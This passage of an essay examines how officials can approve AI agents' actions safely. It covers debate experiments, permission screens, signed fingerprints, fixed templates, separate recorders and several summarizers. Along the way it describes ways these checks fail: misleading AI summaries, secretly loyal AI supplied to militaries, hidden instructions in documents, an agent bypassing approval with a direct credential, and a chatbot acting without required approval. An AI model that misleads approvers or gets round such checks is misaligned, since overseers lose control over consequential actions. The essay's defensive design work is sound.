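Debate improved people's judgement in both experiments, and consultancy did not. But people in Carro and colleagues' experiment were choosing between two statements, so 57.6% is only a little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had only about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the gap between their final scores could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues' experiment provides stronger evidence that debate beats consultancy.

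That experiment also measured the effect of misleading advice. Of the people who started with the right answer and then heard a consultant argue for the wrong one, only 49.3% still had the right answer at the end. Across all consultancy sessions combined, people were right about 84% of the time after hearing from a correct consultant and 37% after hearing from an incorrect one. After a debate, they were right 70% of the time.

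On these figures, an adviser who is right more than about 70% of the time would serve people better than a debate. Most summarizers are probably right far more often than that, so a ministry that replaced a good summary with a debate might make worse decisions on ordinary requests. The case for opposing descriptions depends on the rare requests where the summary misleads, because debate then nearly doubles the chance of a correct judgement. Whether this benefit outweighs the extra errors on ordinary requests depends on how much worse it is to approve a bad request than to refuse a good one.

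Carro and colleagues also studied groups. The majority vote of people who read the same debate was correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Under threshold approval, signers who have all read both sides may therefore lose little by voting without a meeting, although a meeting would still help if each had read something different.

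Replacing the human judge with an AI is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. On panels of copies of one model, judges in a correct minority abandoned the right answer more often than judges in a wrong minority adopted it. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

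### Second opinions, two-sided explanations and a citizens' panel

A second account can be a separate opinion instead of part of a debate. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, studied people who made decisions with an AI system's recommendation and sometimes saw a second opinion as well. When the second opinion always appeared beside the first, people followed fewer wrong recommendations but also rejected more correct ones. It made no difference whether the second opinion came from a person or another AI. In some cases, letting people decide when to ask for a person's opinion reduced over-reliance without making them reject more correct recommendations. However, the officials in the access-list case might never ask, because nothing about a routine update would prompt them to.

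Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 people check factual claims. Those who read an AI model's explanation worked faster than those who used a search engine and were about as accurate overall, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. Having the model explain both why a claim might be true and why it might be false reduced this over-reliance, but people still did no better than with the search engine. Both explanations came from one model, so they could share gaps, while search results led people to outside sources.

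In Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review, which began in 2010, around two dozen randomly chosen voters spend several days on one ballot measure. They question campaigners from both sides and outside experts, then write a page for the official state voters' pamphlet with their main findings and the best arguments for and against. This combines the two remedies, because opposing advocates supply the facts and people with no assigned side write the description.

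One of the first panels considered Measure 73, which set long mandatory sentences for certain repeat offenders. The panel noted on its page that the measure would give prosecutors more leverage in plea bargaining, which voters could easily miss. It opposed the measure by 21 votes to 3. Researchers who studied the review found that voters who read the page knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it. The measure still passed with about 57% of the vote, and many voters had never read the page.

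Measure 73 is a rare example of a neutral group informing voters of a material consequence. But the panel took two dozen people days of work, and the campaigns had strong reasons to inform it. A ministry could put that much work into reviewing a change to its command structure, if it recognised the change as one, but not into reviewing every update to an access list.

### Blanket refusal, false balance and the better arguer

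An opposing writer has to object to every request, including the good ones. If signers take every objection seriously, they may refuse far too many requests. With one bad request in 100, signers who were right 70% of the time, as people were after Rahman and colleagues' debates, would refuse 297 good requests for every seven bad ones they stopped. Two other findings also suggest that signers may refuse too much. Lu and colleagues found that people with a constant second opinion rejected more correct advice, and there is evidence from product reviews that negative summaries influence readers more than positive ones.

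Signers would probably refuse less often than this calculation suggests. They would know that most requests are sound, and most access-list updates are easier to judge than a disputed medical claim. Debate also doesn't seem to make people doubt everything. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people with mainstream views on COVID-19 abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions. The ministry could also let the opposing writer report that it found no material objection. Signers could then focus on the other cases, but whoever controls the opposing writer could use this option to suppress its objections.

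Two texts of equal length can also create false balance, making a request look like a close call when it isn't, especially to a reader who can't judge the arguments. Assigning sides only when there is a real disagreement might avoid this. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps only questions on which two expert models already disagree, then compares a debate between fixed sides with a discussion in which the experts try to settle the matter together. Another option is to publish how many people held each view, as Oregon's panels do, so that a reader who sees a vote of 21 to 3 knows the panel wasn't evenly divided.

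The more serious objection is that the better arguer may win even when it is wrong. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 369 people in which presentation alone moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points, whether towards the true side or the false one. That is slightly more than people gained from debate in Rahman and colleagues' experiment. Stronger AI systems may make the problem worse. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four kinds of contest between an AI system and its overseer. The overseer did best in debate, but its success fell in all four as the system grew stronger.

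Khan and colleagues' results are the best reply, because their judges became more accurate when both debaters argued more persuasively. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports tentative evidence from AI judges that models argue more persuasively for positions that match their own beliefs, which also favours the honest side. Neither result is very reassuring if the requester's writer is a far stronger model than its opponent, so a ministry would need to give both sides models of similar ability.

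The weaker arguer has a better chance when the other side has left something out. An opponent that has found the commander's entry can quote it alongside the definition of group C, and an official can check both in a minute. The requester's writer can argue that the change is sensible but can't deny that it exists. When the dispute is about what a ship is carrying, and the evidence is ambiguous intercepts, the opponent has no such line to quote, and the more persuasive writer may well win.

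## Proposed signing procedures and the objections to them

Published proposals for government AI mostly concern who must approve an action and who supplies the system. Davidson and colleagues want several officials to approve large military orders. They also want militaries to buy AI from several independent providers, so that one provider with secretly loyal systems could not stage a coup alone. They add that this fails if every provider builds its products with AI from a single developer, since that developer could subvert them all. Buying summarizers from three contractors has the same weakness, because all three may run on one model.

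Forethought, the research group that published their paper, has since released *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, which lists multi-party authorization among several ways to make it harder to turn autonomous weapons on domestic opponents. Others include a cap on how much autonomous force one person can command, and geofencing, which limits where a weapon will work. The article offers these ideas for others to develop and doesn't work out how the authorization would run.

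*EP-QUORUM*, a draft IETF specification, requires each approver of an AI agent's action to sign a separate record containing the same digital fingerprint of the action. The action goes ahead only if a set number of different people sign before a deadline. The IETF sets technical standards for the internet, and a draft has no official standing until the IETF adopts it.

No published proposal seems to give each signer a separately written description. The procedure below therefore combines existing parts, most of which engineers and regulators designed for payments, cryptocurrency or programming.

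### What approval screens show now

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for AI agents and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Twelve of the proposed systems are designed to spare users the work of setting permissions, and five of those predict what the user would allow without asking. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user constantly or to let an AI reviewer decide with little explanation.

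A setting that is supposed to require human approval may not always do so. Michael and Roesner saw Claude's chatbot create an email draft without asking, although it was set to "Needs approval". They found no way to prevent this except by blocking the tool entirely. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that its permissions covered, but its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or deny anything. Both products may have changed since.

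*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examined 15 systems that pause for approval and found that most request approval for a single command or call. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers a built-in approval feature for its Bedrock agents. The agent passes the function's name and parameters to the application that called it, and the application presents them to the user. In the ministry, whoever built that application would decide whether officials saw 400 raw entries or a single sentence.

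Most of the proposed systems guard against an agent that makes mistakes or that an outsider has tricked, so they would not help against a dishonest insider either. Of the 21 systems, Michael and Roesner found only one that accounts for a malicious provider and only one that accounts for malicious users.

### A procedure built from existing parts

The access-list update could go wrong if the summary says something false, leaves something out, or frames the update misleadingly, or if a different action is executed. The table shows how far six possible safeguards would prevent each failure.

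| Safeguard | False statement | Omission | Framing | Different action runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding to the exact request | No | No | No | Yes |
| Text generated by fixed rules | Yes, about the entries | Yes for entries, not for their effects | Partly | No |
| Consequences from a separate recorder | Partly | Yes, where records are complete | Partly | No |
| A different summarizer for each signer | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
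| An opposing description | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Comparison and a permanent record | Partly | Partly | Partly | No, but it helps prove it afterwards |

### Binding approval to the exact request

Each signer binds their approval to the full request by signing its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Just before execution, the machine recomputes the fingerprint and proceeds only if it matches the signed one and enough people have signed.

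This works only if the AI system has no other way to take the action. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of an agent that can skip the approval step because it holds a credential that lets it merge its changes directly into a shared program. The ministry would therefore have to let only the component that checks signatures edit the access list.

European banks already run a system of this kind. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389*, a customer who approves an online payment generates a code that is valid once, for one amount and one payee. If she approves a payment of €80 to a bookshop and malware changes the payee, the code becomes invalid.

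The regulation also requires the bank to make the customer aware of the amount and the payee, and to protect that information from tampering at every stage of the approval. Bybit's signers lacked this protection from tampering, so attackers could make the page show one transfer while the devices signed another.

The duty is weaker for a batch of payments. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, the European Banking Authority answered a question about customers who approve hundreds of payments at once. It said the code must cover every payee, but the customer need only be able to check the list. An access-list procedure modelled on this rule would bind all 400 entries and put a link to them on the screen. The ministry would then have met its duty even if the three officials approved the loss of the veto without opening the link.

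A similar duty for government approvals would need to name the facts that a signer must see. That is easy for payments, because nearly every payment has an amount and a payee. The essential facts are less obvious for permission updates, but whose authority changes, and how, would be a reasonable start. Lawmakers could require that information on the first screen, so that a signer would see it without asking.

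Binding would stop someone from swapping the approved update for a later file with the same name. Michael and Roesner cite a study of web agents in which the permissions users selected did not always match those that took effect, so this concern is real. Binding would not prevent the other three failures.

Someone could also get around a simple fingerprint by rewriting the document that defines group C after the officials sign. The request and its fingerprint would stay the same, but the request would have a different effect. *Guarded Commits* notes a related gap on the code-hosting site GitHub, where approval checks bind an approval to the code change but not to a frozen copy of the evidence or to the version of the policy in force. The ministry should therefore include the group definitions in the fingerprint.

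A signing procedure could also check the result. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes binding approval to an action's effect and showing that effect on a display the agent doesn't control. Developers of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum are exploring an automatic check. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) explains that a valid signature doesn't guarantee the result a user wanted. A proposal from Ethereum (2025) would let a program inspect everything a transaction has changed and undo the transaction if a check fails.

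For the access list, the check could be "The same people can veto orders as before." The system would reverse any routine update that broke this rule, even if every official had misread the description. Someone has to write the check once for all future updates, which is much easier than remembering to ask about vetoes each time. A legitimate change to someone's veto would need a separate request that openly sets the check aside.

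### Text generated by fixed rules

Unlike a simpler program with fixed rules, a language model selects what to include, so it can leave out the commander's entry.

Ethereum's developers have built a standard for this, called clear signing. Bruikman (2026), in *Clear Signing*, announced its launch in May 2026 by a group of wallet developers, security firms and the Ethereum Foundation, who wanted to stop people from approving transactions they can't read. The format, *ERC-7730*, consists of templates for sentences such as "Send {value} to {to}". A wallet, the software or device that signs a transaction, identifies the function the transaction calls, decodes its parameters and inserts them into the template. The user then reads an amount and a recipient instead of a string of code.

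Before it uses a template, the wallet must check that the template belongs to the program the transaction calls. If it finds no template for a function, it should display a warning such as "Unknown function" with the raw values, and it must not apply a template written for something else.

The ministry would need only a few templates for its access list, such as "Renew the credential of {person} until {date}", "Close the account of {person}" and "Move {person} from {group} to {group}". A program would apply them to all 400 entries and count the results. The officials would see 371 renewals, 28 closures and one move.

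This prevents false statements about the entries and ensures that none are left out. But the summary can still omit an entry's effect. For example, "Move the regional commander from group B to group C" doesn't mention the veto. The template's author could add a line that looks up which powers the person loses, but only if they know that such powers matter. Framing also remains a problem to some extent, because the move could appear on the last line of a long page. A rule that lists the rarest kinds of change first would put it at the top.

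#### Who writes and checks the templates

Ethereum's procedure relies on the developers of each application to write its templates, because they know best what it does. In the ministry, the supplier of the permission system would write them, and might also supply the AI that is requesting permission. The supplier would have less room to mislead than a summarizer's developer has, because a template is short, public and the same for every request. But a template can mark a field as one the user should never see.

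Some fields are technical filler, so hiding them can be sensible. The standard has a stricter option that hides a field only while it holds an expected value and otherwise raises an error. A ministry could allow only this option, so that the new group in the commander's entry would either appear on the screen or raise an error.

Independent reviewers are supposed to catch bad templates. According to Sourcify's *Making Clear Signing the default on Ethereum*, the Ethereum Foundation hosts the collection of templates, anyone can copy it, and auditors can sign statements that a template accurately describes what a program does. Each wallet decides which auditors to trust. Under *ERC-8283*, a proposal to keep the collection on the blockchain itself, a template's presence there is likewise no reason to trust it.

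The standard's security section describes several attacks that a careless review would miss. Someone could fill the collection with well-formed but misleading templates. A correct template can also display a deceptive value. If the creator of a currency ends its name with "to" followed by a well-known person's address, the screen will show that person as the recipient, followed by the real one. In the ministry, someone could name a group "B (renewed)", and the template would display a move from B to B (renewed).

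Missing templates are another problem. In an online discussion of the standard, *EIP-7730*, one participant expected users to keep signing blindly for many years, until templates cover almost everything they use. The participant also wanted wallets to distinguish a template that never existed from one that reviewers had withdrawn as malicious, since a user may ignore the first warning but should certainly stop at the second. A ministry has an easier task because its access list allows only a few changes, and it could reject any request without a template.

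Fixed rules suit requests that can be understood from their parameters. They would have done little to help the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship. A template could have stated the ship's name and position correctly, but the error was in the reason for boarding it.

### Consequences from a separate recorder

To learn what group C means, the officials need facts from outside the request. Hossain and colleagues propose taking these from a monitor that the acting AI cannot edit. They summarise their approach in four principles: restate what the user intended, bind the review to the exact action, work out the action's consequence, and keep every claim checkable.

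For the access list, the recorder would log the request and the documents it depends on. A program would then compare who can veto orders before and after the update. The officials would read "The regional commander loses the power to veto orders", with links to entry 400 and the definition of group C. If the program couldn't open that definition, the line would read "Powers of group C: not available".

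The visible gap matters because, if the program left the line out, officials would see the same screen as for an update that doesn't affect anyone's powers. When the gap is shown, an official has a specific reason to wait and knows which document to request.

A recorder like this would prevent the omission if its sources were complete and its rules covered vetoes. Hossain and colleagues' monitor missed some violations even with full records, so officials shouldn't read a blank as proof that nothing is wrong. The links would make a false sentence easier to catch, and a plain statement of the loss would leave less room for framing. But the recorder can't correct a false source, so it would have confirmed the outdated entry for the building in Minab.

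#### Secret sources

Some signers may not be allowed to follow the links. The definition of group C might be classified, or the request might rest on an intercepted message that only a few people can read. Forethought points out that much government use of AI in defence and intelligence is secret, and that legislatures often lack access to it.

The recorder could show the consequence, withhold the source, and name an official who is cleared to check the source. This gives the other signers more information, but they must trust the recorder and the official who checked. That official should not report to the requester, because the extra signatures add very little if everyone who can read the source works for the requester.

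Secrecy is a weaker objection to the access-list procedure than it first appears, because anyone authorized to decide who can veto military orders should also be cleared to read what the groups on the list mean. If an official lacks that clearance, the ministry should have chosen a different signer.

### A different summarizer for each signer

Templates and recorders can report only what their designers anticipated. Summarizers are more flexible, and three of them may pick out different things. In the persuasion models, however, three descriptions from one writer with a stake in the outcome can get more bad requests approved than a single shared description, so it matters who controls each summarizer.

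Suppose the three signers come from the ministry's operations staff, its inspectorate and the parliamentary defence committee. Each institution chooses its own model, writes its own instructions and receives the request directly from the recorder. The requester writes none of the descriptions. The inspectorate might instruct its summarizer to report any change in a person's authority, even if nobody in operations has thought to.

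In the access-list case, using three summarizers gives three chances for the veto to be mentioned. It also makes it harder to coordinate how the summaries are framed. But models tend to make the same mistakes, and all three summarizers would read the same source documents. A hidden instruction in one document could mislead all of them, especially if the institutions had bought similar models.

#### If someone captures one summarizer

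An attacker who controls one summarizer can make it hide problems or object to everything. The damage depends on the approval rule. Suppose the signer who reads that summarizer's output always follows it, while each of the other two signers independently approves 10% of bad requests and 95% of good ones.

| The captured summarizer | 2 of 3 must approve | All 3 must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Hides every problem: bad requests approved | 19% | 1% |
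| Objects to everything: good requests approved | 90% | 0% |

Unanimity protects much better against a hidden problem, but it lets one captured summarizer block every request. This would be serious if, for example, the ministry urgently needed to remove a commander who had defected.

Wrongful blocking is easier to notice, though. If a summarizer flags 50 harmless renewals in a row, the signer will soon stop believing it and can read the template text, the recorder's findings or a colleague's description instead. A summarizer that hides one problem in a thousand requests gives no such warning. This supports requiring unanimity when a request changes someone's authority and accepting two of three for ordinary updates. Only the institution that owns a faulty summarizer should replace it, because a ministry that could replace the inspectorate's summarizer could also take control of it.

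#### Control of the models and the data

Giving each institution its own summarizer may only move control elsewhere. If a central office decides which models are secure enough for government use, it could approve only those that tend to overlook certain changes. Whoever supplies the source data has even more influence, because no summarizer can report a fact missing from all its sources.

Under European payment rules, customers can list trusted payees, and banks may let them pay anyone on the list without the usual security check. But adding a name or otherwise changing the list requires the full check. A government could follow this precedent by requiring every signer's approval for any change to its approved models, templates or group definitions. Such changes should be rare enough for officials to examine them properly.

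This makes quiet control harder, but it doesn't deal with source data that was wrong from the start. At least one institution needs a separate source to catch such errors. For instance, the inspectorate could ask the commander's office which orders it can currently veto. But a separate source on a ship's cargo may not exist.

#### Cost

Producing an extra summary adds very little work compared with the time officials spend on the procedure. If the ministry handled 1,000 requests a year and three signers each spent 15 minutes on every request, they would spend 750 hours a year. If only 20 of those requests changed anyone's authority, and the full procedure applied only to them, it would take 15 hours.

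The ministry would have to sort requests by their contents, because the requester chooses the title. The fixed rules can do this. In the access-list case, they would send the 399 renewals and closures through a quick check and hold back the commander's entry as a separate request. An official would then see that change on its own, which is probably the most useful thing the procedure could do for her.

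Requesters might respond by splitting a large change into small ones that each qualify for the quick check. The payment rules also address such splitting. A bank may skip the security check for an online payment of up to €30, but only while such payments since the last check total no more than €100 or number no more than five in a row. A limit on how many accounts one requester can close in a week would work similarly for access lists.

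### An opposing description

The opposing writer would receive everything the recorder holds and look for the strongest accurate reason to refuse. The ministry could limit it to three objections, each with a link to the evidence, to keep it from listing many trivial ones.

For the access list, it would quote entry 400 beside the definition of group C and point out that "routine update" is a strange title for a change to the chain of command. This would expose a false statement about authority and counter most of the framing. It would also supply the missing information if the writer had the definition and understood it. In the debate experiments, people who read both sides still made many mistakes, so an official should follow the link before deciding who is right.

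The commander is also a natural opponent for the ministry, knowing what the veto is for and having every reason to defend it. Telling people when a request would reduce their authority takes little effort and doesn't rely on AI, but it won't always be possible. If the ministry suspects the commander of planning a mutiny, for example, a warning could be disastrous. A judge or an officer outside the commander's region could then receive the notice instead and argue the commander's side.

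### Comparing descriptions and keeping them

Under a 2-of-3 rule, one good description makes no difference if the other two signers never see it, so the signers should compare descriptions before any signature counts. Each official could first read her own description and record a provisional decision, so that a confident colleague doesn't decide for everyone. Software would then compare the three texts and list first any point that appears in only one of them. All three officials would see the commander's lost veto, and they could open entry 400 to check whether it was real.

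Comparison software supplied by the requester could hide the difference. Showing the full descriptions beside the list of differences would limit this risk, but the officials would have more to read. They can also telephone each other, which may work just as well as the software for three people and one important request.

The ministry should keep every version. According to *Guarded Commits*, an approval log may record what a person decided without preserving the evidence they reviewed. An open-source tool described in Bernstein's *Approval cards v2* stores a tamper-evident record of each approval screen, including a fingerprint of the action's parameters, the agent's stated reasons, a risk score and instructions for undoing the action. An investigator can then prove both what the approver was told and what she approved.

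A permanent record would help an auditor find a writer who misleads different signers about different requests. It would also discourage officials from configuring a summarizer to hide something. Forethought proposes that the US government keep comprehensive logs of its AI use and treat them as federal records, which would make them harder to destroy. It notes that government contracts often forbid AI companies from retaining any data, so the government would have to store the logs itself.

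A later audit can't restore a veto in time to stop an order. If the update was part of a coup, its planners might also control the ministry's archive by then. Sending copies to the parliamentary committee and a court as soon as the officials sign would at least let someone outside the ministry raise the alarm.

#### Emergencies

The summarizers can all work at once, so most of the delay comes from finding three officials and giving them time to read. That delay may be acceptable for a change to an access list but not for a decision to shoot down an incoming missile. For decisions that urgent, officials can use the full procedure only beforehand, to approve the rules under which the system will act.

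Many security systems also have a "break-glass" option, which lets someone act at once in an emergency and triggers a review afterwards. A lecture slide from UT Austin recommends either this or two-person approval for irreversible actions by AI agents, such as deleting data. The choice between them matters for the ministry, because an official could avoid the other signers by declaring an emergency.

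The ministry could restrict the emergency route to reversible actions that don't increase anyone's power to use force. An official could then suspend a hijacked account in seconds, and the suspension would lapse after a day unless the other signers confirmed it. Removing a commander's veto should not qualify, even for a day, because units could carry out an unlawful order in that time.

This restriction will sometimes do harm, for example if a commander really is blocking the defence of a city and the third signer can't be reached. Naming deputies for each signer would reduce that danger, provided each deputy comes from the same institution as the signer. Forethought acknowledges that safeguards could slow a democracy's adoption of AI while it faces foreign competitors, and prefers rules that add real protection with little delay. By that standard, separating the commander's entry from the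 399 routine ones is easy to defend, because it slows down only the change that needs attention.
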